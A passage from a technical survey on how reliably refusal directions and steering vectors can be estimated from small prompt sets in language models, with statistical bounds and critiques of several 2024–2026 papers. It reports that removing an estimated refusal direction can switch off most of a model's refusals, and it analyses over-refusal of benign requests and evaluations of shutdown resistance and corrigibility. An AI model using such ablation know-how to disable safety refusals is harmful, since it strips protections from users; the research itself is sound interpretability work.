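Turning the bound into a number of prompts requires knowing how ‖E‖ shrinks as n grows. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for normally distributed data with mean zero, the average of ‖E‖ is λ₁ times the larger of √(D/n) and D/n, up to constant factors, where D is the effective dimension of A (its trace divided by λ₁). The number of coordinates d does not appear in this expression, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be easy to estimate if most of the data's variance lies in a few directions.

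Activation differences do not have mean zero, but multiplying each by a random sign gives them mean zero and leaves every product δᵢδᵢᵀ unchanged. Koltchinskii and Lounici also extend their upper bound to subgaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For heavier tails, they quote a bound that replaces the trace with the expected squared length of the longest vector in the sample and includes an extra factor that grows with log d. One prompt with an extreme activation could then dominate the error.

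Combining the two results gives

sin Θ ≤ 2C (λ₁/Δ) (√(D/n) + D/n)

where C is an unspecified constant. Take C = 1, an effective dimension of 40, 200 prompts and a gap of half the top eigenvalue. The bound is 2 × 2 × (0.447 + 0.2), or about 2.6. A sine can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. The bound drops below 1 at about 930 prompts and reaches 0.3, an angle of 17 degrees, at about 8,100.

When n is much larger than D, the requirement simplifies to

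n ≈ D (2λ₁ / (Δ sin Θ))²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same bound. If the gap is a tenth of the top eigenvalue, a bound of 0.3 requires about 180,000 prompts.

The choice of rank can matter even more. Suppose the eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional matrix fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which makes the effective dimension about 8.9. Guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.3 takes about 1,800 prompts for the first direction, but about 4.8 million for the first ten, because the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues differ by only 1/110. A rule such as "keep 95 per cent of the variance" does not take gaps into account, so it will often cut a smooth spectrum between two eigenvalues that are this close.

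### Why the guarantee is so pessimistic

These figures are worst-case guarantees. They allow for an error matrix arranged in the most damaging way, whereas random prompts produce errors that point in all directions. The full Davis–Kahan theorem partly accounts for this. In the version that the lecture notes prove, the numerator includes only the part of E that links kept directions to dropped ones, because errors within either group do not move the subspace. The common form instead uses the norm of the whole error matrix, ‖E‖, because it is easier to bound.

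Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that the classical bound guarantees an error of 1 per cent only if the gap is about 157 times ‖E‖. They derive a bound that, apart from constants, a logarithm and a factor for the number of large eigenvalues, is

‖E‖/λₖ + x/Δ

Here x is the largest value of |uᵢᵀEuⱼ| for any two leading eigenvectors uᵢ and uⱼ of A. It measures how strongly the error E couples those directions, and it can be tiny for random noise. For example, a symmetric 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random entries with variance 1 stretches some unit vector to a length of about 128, but the coupling between two fixed perpendicular directions is typically about 1.

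The new bound explains why eigenvectors often do better than the classical theorem guarantees, but it doesn't help with only a few hundred prompts. It requires a gap of at least 4‖E‖ and at most λₖ/4. If the constant in the covariance error is 1 and the effective dimension is 40, meeting both conditions for the leading direction takes more than 11,000 prompts. With that many prompts, the first term of the bound is still about 4.8 when its constant of 24 and its logarithm are included.

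### The typical error in the spiked covariance model

Predicting the typical error requires assumptions about the noise. The spiked covariance model assumes a single signal direction and noise of equal variance in every direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes each data point in the model as the sum of a signal part and a noise part:

x = √s · z · u + g

where u is a fixed unit vector, z is a standard normal number that differs between data points, and g is noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates. The variance along u is 1 + s, so s is the excess variance due to the signal. Write γ for d/n.

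Suppose first that the analyst knew z for every data point. Averaging the points with those weights would work like a difference in means with a noise ratio of d/s, so the squared cosine with the true direction would be 1/(1 + γ/s). PCA has to infer the weights from the same noisy data, which adds a numerator:

cos²(estimate, truth) ≈ (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

The formula holds when s is above √γ. Below that threshold, the leading estimated eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to the true one, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024). Statisticians call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) gives the same condition as d/n < s². PCA therefore needs more than d/s² prompts to recover any part of the true direction.

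The table gives the predicted cosine between the estimated and the true direction for d = 4,096.

| Excess variance s | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With 200 prompts, the threshold is about 4.5. At s = 4, PCA finds nothing, but an average with known weights would still have a cosine of 0.40 with the true direction. For contrast prompts, the weights are known because the analyst knows which prompt in each pair is harmful. A difference in means uses this information and has no threshold, so it can recover a weak direction that PCA would miss.

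With s = 100 and 200 prompts, the guarantee is far from the typical error. The effective dimension is about 41 and the gap is 99 per cent of the top eigenvalue, which is close to ideal. Even so, the worst-case bound with C = 1 is 1.3, which is too large to guarantee anything. The predicted cosine is 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees.

*Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) analyses spiked models with several signal directions. It finds that, in the intermediate regime, the estimate lies at a predictable angle to the true direction, but at a random position on the cone around it. Two estimates from separate prompts therefore agree less with each other than with the true direction, as with differences in means. The expected cosine between the two estimates is about 0.83 at s = 100 and 0.26 at s = 10.

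Estimated eigenvalues are also misleading when d is large. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) summarises three effects that Johnstone and Paul identified: the eigenvalues spread out, they are biased, and the eigenvectors do not converge to the true ones when d grows in proportion to n. If all 4,096 true eigenvalues are 1, then 200 prompts produce 200 eigenvalues between about 12 and 30, and the other 3,896 are zero. A plot of this spectrum could easily suggest low-rank structure that does not exist. The estimated eigenvalue of a signal above the threshold is also too large, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes. At s = 10, the true eigenvalue of 11 would appear as about 33.5, barely above the largest noise eigenvalue. These distortions and the threshold disappear when the number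 of prompts is far larger than d, but safety directions are almost never estimated from that much data.

### Uneven variance in real activations

Real activations have uneven variance, so the spiked model's predictions can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the noise had variance 1 along 100 directions and none along the rest, 100 would replace 4,096 in the formula. With 200 prompts, the cosine for a signal of s = 10 would then be 0.97 instead of 0.51.

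Noise concentrated in a few directions can also outrank a strong signal. Suppose the total noise variance is still 4,096, but half of it lies in 20 directions, about 102 in each. A signal of s = 100 then ranks behind all 20, and more prompts will not make it the leading eigenvector. Recovering it requires a subspace of rank 21, and at that rank the signal has to be separated only from the weak remaining noise. A subspace of rank 20 would leave out the signal, and it would also be unstable because the 20th and 21st eigenvalues are almost equal.

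*Spiked sample covariance matrices with possibly multiple bulk components* (2017) extends the theory to uneven noise, with examples that include noise variances from about 0.43 to 2.33. The threshold then depends on the whole distribution of noise variances, which an analyst would have to estimate from the same few prompts.

Shared topics and massive activations cause trouble here as well, because either can create a dominant eigenvector that has little to do with safety.

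### Why centring changes the answer

Subtracting the average difference before the decomposition changes which matrix the analyst is estimating. Without centring, the true matrix is

A = Σ + μμᵀ

where μ is the true mean difference and Σ is the covariance of the differences around it. Centring removes μμᵀ, so the principal components describe how the differences vary around the mean shift. If they vary mostly in directions unrelated to μ, the centred subspace can miss the shift completely.

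Even without centring, the first singular vector can miss the mean shift, as in the earlier four-pair example. Suppose μ is perpendicular to every direction in which the differences vary. Then μ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ‖μ‖², while the largest eigenvalue of Σ is t‖μ‖² divided by the effective dimension of Σ. The first singular vector therefore points along μ only if the noise ratio t is smaller than that effective dimension. If the effective dimension is 50, the eigenvalue for μ is five times the largest noise eigenvalue when t = 10, but half of it when t = 100. In the second case, the first singular vector is a noise direction even with unlimited prompts, although a difference in means from 500 pairs would still have a cosine of 0.91 with μ.

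At higher ranks, the loss of the mean shift can be hard to notice. In the same idealised case, suppose μ ranks among the top five uncentred directions. The uncentred subspace of rank 5 is then spanned by μ and the four strongest noise directions, while the centred one is spanned by the five strongest noise directions. The two subspaces share four dimensions, so their average squared cosine is 0.8. That looks like good agreement, even though the centred subspace is missing μ, the direction the analyst was looking for.

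Some researchers apply PCA to the pooled activations from both prompt sets instead of to the differences. Centring on the overall mean then preserves the contrast, because the two groups lie on opposite sides of that mean. With sets of equal size, however, the shift contributes only μμᵀ/4 to the covariance, a quarter of its strength in the differences. Pooling also loses the noise reduction from matched pairs. If the activations within a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of contrast to noise is ten times higher in the pairwise differences than in the pooled data.

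Im and Li found that the difference in means also outperformed PCA on behaviours other than refusal. Averaged over all seven behaviours in their multiple-choice tests, steering with the difference in means produced the target answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for PCA of either the differences or the pooled activations. With two options per question, the PCA directions did little better than guessing. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, they plotted the activations along each steering vector. The difference in means clearly separated the positive and negative examples, but the PCA direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated them. They tested one model and applied every vector at layer 13, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other models. The algebra does predict that PCA will fail in this way when the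 behaviour is not the main source of variation.

Centring is still the right choice for some questions, such as how the shift differs between kinds of harmful request, because it removes the mean shift.

### How recent work uses these bounds

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break*, look for the first wrong step in a language model's reasoning and keep the mean shift in their calculation. They take the leading eigenvectors of

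(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states at first errors, μ₀ and C₀ are those at correct steps, and α sets how strongly to suppress directions that vary a lot during correct reasoning. They prove that with α = 1 the resulting subspace best separates first errors from correct steps, as measured by average squared distance from the correct states. They also note that if normalisation removed the mean shift, only the difference in covariances would remain. They cite the Davis–Kahan theorem for stability in finite samples. Their matrix combines estimates from two groups, so whichever group is harder to estimate can limit the accuracy of the whole. That will often be the first errors, because a reasoning trace contains at most one.

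*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies features that span several dimensions, such as months of the year, which form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active components, usually gives each component one direction and so splits such a ring into many pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi replace the single directions with subspaces and derive polynomial bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate a subspace. However, sparse autoencoders often train on billions of hidden states, and an analyst cannot tell from a growth rate alone whether 128 prompts are enough.

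Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle*, makes the most direct attempt at a practical rule. Rajput divides a high-probability bound on ‖E‖ by the spectral gap to get the trust ratio, and calls a direction "not identifiable" once the ratio reaches one half. At that ratio, the bound of Yu and colleagues reaches 1 and two neighbouring eigenvalues can first swap places. "Not identifiable" is too strong for typical data, because an estimated subspace can still be accurate when the bound no longer guarantees it. In the spiked example with s = 100 and 200 prompts, the ratio is about 0.67 with C = 1, yet the predicted cosine is 0.91.

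The result also depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the error. Rajput's default formula uses the full number of coordinates instead of the effective dimension. For 4,096 coordinates and 200 prompts, it would give a trust ratio of at least 12 even with the largest possible gap, and a ratio below one half would require more than 10,000 prompts. Rajput also found the formula too pessimistic for real features and replaced it with the smaller of two estimates. One assumes an effective dimension of four times the rank. The other is the size of the difference between the matrices from two halves of the data, which is typically about twice the error of the full-sample matrix.

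With this replacement, the trust ratio had a correlation with the subspace error of 0.92 on rotated images of clothing, 0.87 on features from human-activity sensors, and 0.69 on photographs of office objects. None of these experiments used a language model or tested the one-half rule on real data. For the sensors and office objects, Rajput used thresholds calibrated on the clothing images, trusting the estimated subspace fully up to a ratio of 1 and abandoning it only at 8.

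Removing the estimated nuisance subspace made a classifier worse in all six settings on the sensor data, and Rajput presents this as the main case for checking the ratio first. But Rajput also reports that the nuisance directions in those features overlapped with the ones the classifier needed, so removing a perfectly estimated subspace could have hurt the classifier just as much.

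## The refusal direction under resampled prompts and new datasets

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it as the difference between mean activations on harmful instructions, taken from four datasets, and harmless ones, taken from the general-purpose instruction dataset Alpaca. They called the result an "existence proof" rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction, and acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Their work left open how much the direction would change with different prompts.

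Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this in detail in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Most of their figures come from Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model whose activations have 3,584 coordinates. They took these activations at layer 20, on the token just before the response. They define the refusal direction as the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the mean on benign prompts that it answers. They keep the layer fixed, so their figures don't include variation from the choice of layer.

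### Resampling from one large pool

Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered benign ones, then 100 more directions from non-overlapping sets of 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts. The cosine between these directions and the reference averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The reference uses so many prompts that its own sampling error is negligible, so the mean cosine should equal 1/√(1 + t/32), which gives a noise ratio t of about 2.7.

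However, a table in the same appendix lists 0.92 for this comparison, which would imply a noise ratio of 5.8. Other figures in the appendix are more consistent with 0.96. If the estimates are independent, the cosine between replicates should be about the square of their cosine with the reference. Joad and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.92 between replicates, which matches 0.96², whereas 0.92² is only 0.85. They also computed a direction from refused harmful prompts minus harmful prompts that the model answered. For that direction, the table lists a cosine of 0.93 with the reference, and the cosine between replicates is 0.86, which matches 0.93². The table's 0.92 may therefore be the replicate figure in the wrong place. This reasoning assumes that the replicates also used 32 prompts of each kind, which the paper does not specify.

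With a noise ratio of 2.7, two independently estimated directions would each need about 270 prompts of each kind to agree at 0.99. The worst of the 100 small samples had an error about 1.7 times the typical one, which would be very unlikely if the noise were normally distributed and spread evenly over 50 or more dimensions. The noise must be more concentrated than that, or have heavier tails.

Small samples gave similar results in other models. *RAS* (2026), which scores a model's safety from its activations, compares directions from five separately constructed sets of 11 safe and 11 unsafe prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over layers 22 to 30, the average similarity between directions is 0.94, and the least similar pair has a similarity of 0.89. This would imply a noise ratio of only about 0.7 if the sets were random samples from one population, but five sets written for the same purpose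 may resemble one another more than random samples would. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.98 between directions from 5 and 15 harmful prompts on Llama-3-8B, but it combines the prompts with refusal templates, whose shared wording could account for some of the agreement.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used bootstrap resampling, drawing 64 new sets with replacement from 256 prompt pairs taken from Arditi and colleagues' data. They did this for base and fine-tuned versions of three models. Similarities stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues describe the directions as highly stable.

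Bootstrap cosines are easy to misread, because each resample keeps the noise of the original set and adds about as much again. The expected cosine between a resample and the original direction is

√((1 + t/n) / (1 + 2t/n))

which is 0.71 even when there is no true difference at all. A bootstrap cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an agreement of 0.77 between independent prompt sets, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.44. If Nguyen and colleagues compared resamples with the original direction, the Qwen layers at 0.7 to 0.8 offer little evidence of any reliable direction. If they compared resamples with one another, the same range corresponds to an independent agreement of 0.57 to 0.75.

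### Small pools and overlapping draws

Joad and colleagues also resampled within narrower categories of refusal, such as hate speech or requests for professional advice. They found that directions from the same category agreed at 0.97 to 0.99, and concluded that 32 prompts of each kind are enough to recover a stable direction. After filtering, however, the pools for their main analysis contained only 47 to 128 prompts that call for refusal. Two draws of 32 from a pool of 47 must share at least 17 prompts, and share 22 on average.

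Some of the categories had larger unfiltered pools, so not every comparison necessarily involved this much overlap. The hate speech and advice categories had only 50 prompts each to begin with, so their draws must have overlapped. The effect on the cosine is calculable. Two random draws of m prompts from a pool of N should agree at

(1 + t/N) / (1 + t/m)

For hate speech, the reported 0.989 implies a noise ratio of about 1.1 and an agreement of 0.97 between independent samples. For advice, the same correction lowers 0.977 to 0.93. These are the largest plausible corrections, because they assume the benign prompts overlapped just as much, although those came from a larger pool. Overlap therefore inflated the figures but does not explain the stability.

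The narrowness of the categories matters more. The hate speech and advice prompts come from SorryBench, a benchmark with 44 subcategories, and Joad and colleagues used ten prompts from each. The 50 hate speech prompts therefore cover only five subcategories, and nearly every draw of 32 will include all five. High agreement between such draws doesn't show how adding a sixth subcategory would affect the estimate. Drawing from a broader set of prompts also makes the estimate noisier. For CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply carry out, the five categories taken separately have noise ratios of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, but draws from all of CoCoNot agree at 0.956, which implies a noise ratio of 1.5.

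### A direction from another dataset

XSTest contains unsafe requests alongside safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from 161 harmful XSTest prompts that the model refused and 194 benign ones that it answered. Its mean cosine similarity with directions from their large pool was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

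If the two datasets had the same true direction, the expected cosine between their estimates would be the product of each estimate's cosine with that direction. This product is the noise ceiling. The cosine with the true direction is 0.96 for estimates from 32 prompts of each kind. The XSTest sets are equivalent to about 176 prompts of each kind, so their cosine is 0.99 if the noise ratio is the same. The ceiling is therefore about 0.95, far above the observed 0.70. Sampling error could explain the gap only if XSTest's noise ratio were about 155, but directions from repeated XSTest draws had a cosine of 0.986 with each other, which is too high for that much noise.

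The gap therefore reflects a difference between the two populations of prompts. Dividing 0.70 by the ceiling gives an estimated cosine of 0.74 between the two true directions, an angle of about 43 degrees. By comparison, a 32-prompt estimate is typically 16 degrees from its own true direction.

Much of the difference probably comes from the benign prompts. The direction that contrasts refused with answered harmful prompts uses no benign prompts, and it changes less on XSTest, with a mean cosine of 0.81. Its noise ceiling is also lower, at about 0.89, because the model answered only 32 of XSTest's harmful prompts. Correcting for this noise gives an estimated cosine of 0.91 between the true directions. Ordinary benign prompts differ from harmful ones in both vocabulary and intent, so subtracting them leaves both differences in the direction. XSTest's benign prompts use the same alarming vocabulary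 as its harmful ones, so the vocabulary difference partly cancels.

Within the large pool, the two contrasts have a cosine similarity of only 0.47. The standard refusal direction therefore contains a substantial component that separates harmful requests from benign ones whether or not the model refuses, as Arditi and colleagues suspected.

### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues' main comparison covers 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or content policy. The other four, all from CoCoNot, cover requests that treat the model as human, requests beyond its abilities, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. Cosines between the directions for the 55 pairs of categories range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.55. Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine as 0.4 to 0.6, but only 18 pairs fall in that range. The mean is 0.71 among the seven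 safety directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Agreement within each category is at least 0.93, so sampling error explains very little of the differences between categories.

Subtracting the same benign mean can produce a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions even if the refusal categories are unrelated, so this value isn't evidence that they share half their mechanism. Ten of the 11 directions subtract benign prompts from the same pool, which comes from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. If the benign mean and the means of two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then start at the same corner and are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

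The choice of dataset also seems to affect the estimated directions. Each of the four CoCoNot directions unrelated to safety is a difference between CoCoNot prompts and WildGuardMix prompts. The table shows their average cosines with the safety directions, grouped by the source of each safety direction's prompts.

| Source of harmful prompts | Source of benign prompts | Mean cosine with the four CoCoNot directions |
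|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
| SorryBench (four directions) | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The cosine is highest when both sources match and lowest when neither does. Features such as typical length or phrasing largely cancel in the last two rows, where the harmful and benign prompts come from the same dataset, but can remain in the direction in the first two. Dataset style would produce this pattern, but the categories also differ in content, so the pattern doesn't prove that style is responsible.

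Joad and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the directions reflect topic. They labelled the prompts with 18 subject areas and found that every category covers many of them. They also had a language model rewrite the prompts used to estimate a direction, keeping the topic but changing the request to call for another kind of refusal. Steering with the new direction had a clear effect in one of six cases, where refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In three others, safety-style refusals rose from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. In the remaining two, refusals did not shift towards the target kind. Neither test addresses differences in style between datasets.

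In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied the same model and layer with ten prompts per category. They used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups, to estimate one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, but this value depends on the neutral prompts used to estimate both. A classifier trained on the two categories alone separated them perfectly, with the neutral prompts about halfway between, which confirms that the categories differ. The harmful-request direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference in means computed from the same prompts, so changing the estimator moved the direction about as much as changing the dataset did for Joad and colleagues.

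### Mistaken refusals of benign requests

Models also refuse some benign requests by mistake, which researchers call over-refusal. Joad and colleagues name one of their 11 categories after it, but according to their appendix, the prompts in that category that call for refusal are XSTest's unsafe prompts. A separate analysis computes a direction for mistaken refusals by subtracting activations on benign prompts the model answered from activations on benign prompts it refused. This direction has a mean cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the harmful-refusal direction.

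Noise accounts for little of this gap. Replicates of the mistaken-refusal direction agree at 0.77 and those of the harmful-refusal direction at 0.92, so the noise ceiling is √(0.77 × 0.92), or 0.84. Dividing 0.10 by 0.84 to correct for noise gives 0.12. Joad and colleagues got the same 0.12 by averaging the replicates of each kind before comparing them, which removes much of the noise.

The near-orthogonality does not hold on XSTest. A direction estimated from 23 mistaken refusals in XSTest has a cosine of 0.15 with the mistaken-refusal directions from the large pool, but 0.53 with the harmful-refusal directions. The noise ceiling for the first comparison is about 0.75, so small samples are not the main reason for the low cosine. The two datasets seem to elicit different kinds of mistaken refusal, and those in XSTest look more like refusals of harmful requests. This is plausible because XSTest's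 safe prompts were written to resemble unsafe ones.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, reached a compatible conclusion by varying the task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate, rephrase or analyse the sentiment of texts, some of which contained alarming language. Activations clustered by task, and within each cluster mistaken refusals lay close to the requests that the model answered. This small distance suggests a high noise ratio. The ratio may also be high in Gemma-2, where the replicate figures imply a value of 9.6 for mistaken refusals, about three and a half times that for refusals of harmful requests.

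Maskey and colleagues then extended the experiment to 12 tasks and three models and measured how much of each set of task-specific directions a single direction could capture.

| Model | Harmful refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

They conclude that harmful-refusal directions are consistent across tasks in all three models, but that the evidence for task-dependent mistaken refusals is strong only in Llama. The small samples support that caution, since six tasks produced more than a handful of mistaken refusals, and five of those produced only 11 to 18 each. Even if all six shared one true direction, a single direction would capture only about 79 per cent, assuming the same noise ratio as in Gemma-2. Llama's 46.9 per cent is far below that, but noise could account for much of the shortfall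 from 100 per cent in the other two models.

Maskey and colleagues found that the cosine between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for mistakenly refusing harmless ones was 0.41 in Llama with the original five tasks, 0.67 in the same model with 12 tasks, and 0.90 in Gemma-3. Together with the 0.10 in Gemma-2, these results suggest that the angle between the two directions varies widely across models and prompt sets.

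### Effects on the model's behaviour

Joad and colleagues also tested stability by steering. Increasing the sample from 32 to as many as 128 prompts that call for refusal changed Gemma's refusal and over-refusal rates by at most 4 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the directions are robust, but the rates had almost no room to change, because at the steering strength they used, the model refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and benign prompts whichever direction they added. Two of the paper's tables report results for this setting with 32 prompts, and for one direction they differ by 6 percentage points, which is more than the effect of the larger sample.

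Lower strengths give a better comparison. At 60 per cent of the original strength, over-refusal ranges from 0.47 to 1.00 across directions, so the directions differ in potency. The trade-off between over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts varies less. In the tested cases where over-refusal is about two thirds, the model refuses harmful prompts at a rate between 0.95 and 1.00. This supports the paper's main behavioural claim, that geometrically distinct directions act much like one control for whether the model refuses.

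The directions change how Gemma refuses. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 test cases. The direction for professional advice always produced objections about safety or ethics. The difference was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where safety objections were the most common response to both directions. Khindkar and Povarova found that when they added the harmful-refusal direction while Gemma was answering questions about itself, words related to harmful content rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of equal length. Gemma still refused more than 80 per cent of the time.

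Differences between prompt sets are much larger when the direction is removed. Joad and colleagues removed each direction from the activations and counted how many previously refused harmful prompts the model no longer refused. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 benign WildGuardMix prompts changed 1.8 per cent of refusals, while removing one computed from another 32 of each changed 75.8 per cent. They selected the first set by Gemma's own responses and the second by refusal labels in the dataset. In Qwen-7B-Chat, they computed five directions from different random draws of 33 prompts across all 11 categories, with the same benign prompts each time, and removing them changed between 17 and 64 per cent of refusals. They do not report the cosines between these directions, so it is unclear whether the draws gave very different directions or removal is sensitive to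 small differences.

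## Steering vectors for 36 behaviours under varied sample size and prompt format

The refusal direction is easy to estimate from few prompts. In Gemma-2, its noise ratio was about 2.7, so 32 prompts of each kind gave a fairly accurate estimate. A study of steering vectors for 36 other behaviours in one model found that some were much noisier. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to make a behaviour more or less likely.

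### The datasets and the first evidence of uneven effects

The behaviours come from the model-written evaluations that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. A language model wrote the questions, which cover political and religious views, personality traits, and safety-relevant dispositions such as resistance to being shut down. Each dataset has 1,000 questions with two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For instance, a question about short-sightedness offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

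Researchers turn these questions into steering vectors by contrastive activation addition. They take two copies of each question with opposite answer letters, record the activations at the letter, and average the differences over all the questions without normalizing the result.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the model's preference as the matching answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the other answer's. They added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the line relating strength to average preference.

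Steerability varied widely between behaviours. It also varied between questions, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of them. Some of this variation depended on the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the answer matching the behaviour, but the models were still easier to steer when that answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or had a particular letter, which differed between datasets.

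The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. When the test prompts included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steering was weaker on average, but the ranking of datasets stayed mostly the same. The rank correlation between original and altered prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. *Steering off Course* (2025) also found uneven results for three other steering methods, tested on up to 36 models from 14 families, with many models showing no improvement.

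### How many pairs the vectors need

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked why some behaviours are much harder to steer than others. They used 36 of the datasets and kept Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 13 for comparability. That model dates from 2023, so the results need checking on newer ones. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the experiments in more detail.

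For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.90 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in his steering experiments.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the cosine. At 150 pairs, even pure noise would score √(150/500), or 0.55. For a dataset that scores exactly 0.95 at that size, the earlier correction for overlap gives

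t ≈ (1 − 0.95²) / (0.95²/150 − 1/500) ≈ 24

The subset's vector would then have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction, and vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.86 with each other. These corrected figures are not in the thesis. They are based on the assumptions that the pairs are independent draws from one population and that the noise is spread over many dimensions, although the averages change little if the noise is concentrated in a few.

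The lengths of the differences provide a check. Braun divided the length of each pair's difference by the length of the steering vector. He found that the individual lengths were similar, in which case the square of this length ratio is about 1 + t, where t is the noise ratio. The length ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies noise ratios of about 3 and more than 15. A dataset at the 0.95 threshold would have a length ratio of about 5, placing it among the least steerable.

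| Datasets | Noise ratio t | Cosine to the true direction, 150 pairs | Agreement of two separate sets of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most steerable | about 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Least steerable | above 15 | below 0.95 | below 0.91 |
| Exactly 0.95 on Braun's test | 24 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

A sample of 150 pairs is plenty for the easiest behaviours but leaves a noticeable error for the hardest. A dataset with a noise ratio of 24 would need about 460 pairs for two separate estimates to agree at 0.95.

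Braun and colleagues also say that variation between samples disappears with 200 to 500 pairs, where cosines exceed 0.99. For vectors from separate sets of pairs, that would require a noise ratio below about 2 at 200 pairs, or below about 5 at 500. The most steerable datasets might come close to meeting this requirement, but the least steerable would reach such high cosines only if the samples overlapped heavily.

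Other studies of sample size mostly measured how well the vectors steer. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) used the model-written evaluations with Llama 3 8B and 70B and found that performance levelled off at 80 to 100 examples. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, which removes some of their weights. In one model pruned to 60 per cent sparsity, steering raised the share of coding answers that finished from 34.2 per cent to 52.9–57.6 per cent. Directions from 50 examples per class worked about as well as those from 100 or the full set.

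Steering performance can stop improving with more pairs while the estimated direction is still changing, however. A steering vector is the true mean difference μ plus an error, and μ is the same whatever the sample size. If the model responds roughly linearly, the errors cancel when the steering effect is averaged over many samples of pairs, so the average effect hardly depends on the number of pairs. The error can still harm the model's other abilities. Hao and colleagues found that steering Llama 3 70B with a vector from a single pair lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 60 per cent on average. The loss was 9 per cent with five pairs and 8.4 per cent with 89. Neither the average steering effect nor the MMLU score would show whether two sets of 89 pairs give the same direction.

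### Answer letters as a source of noise

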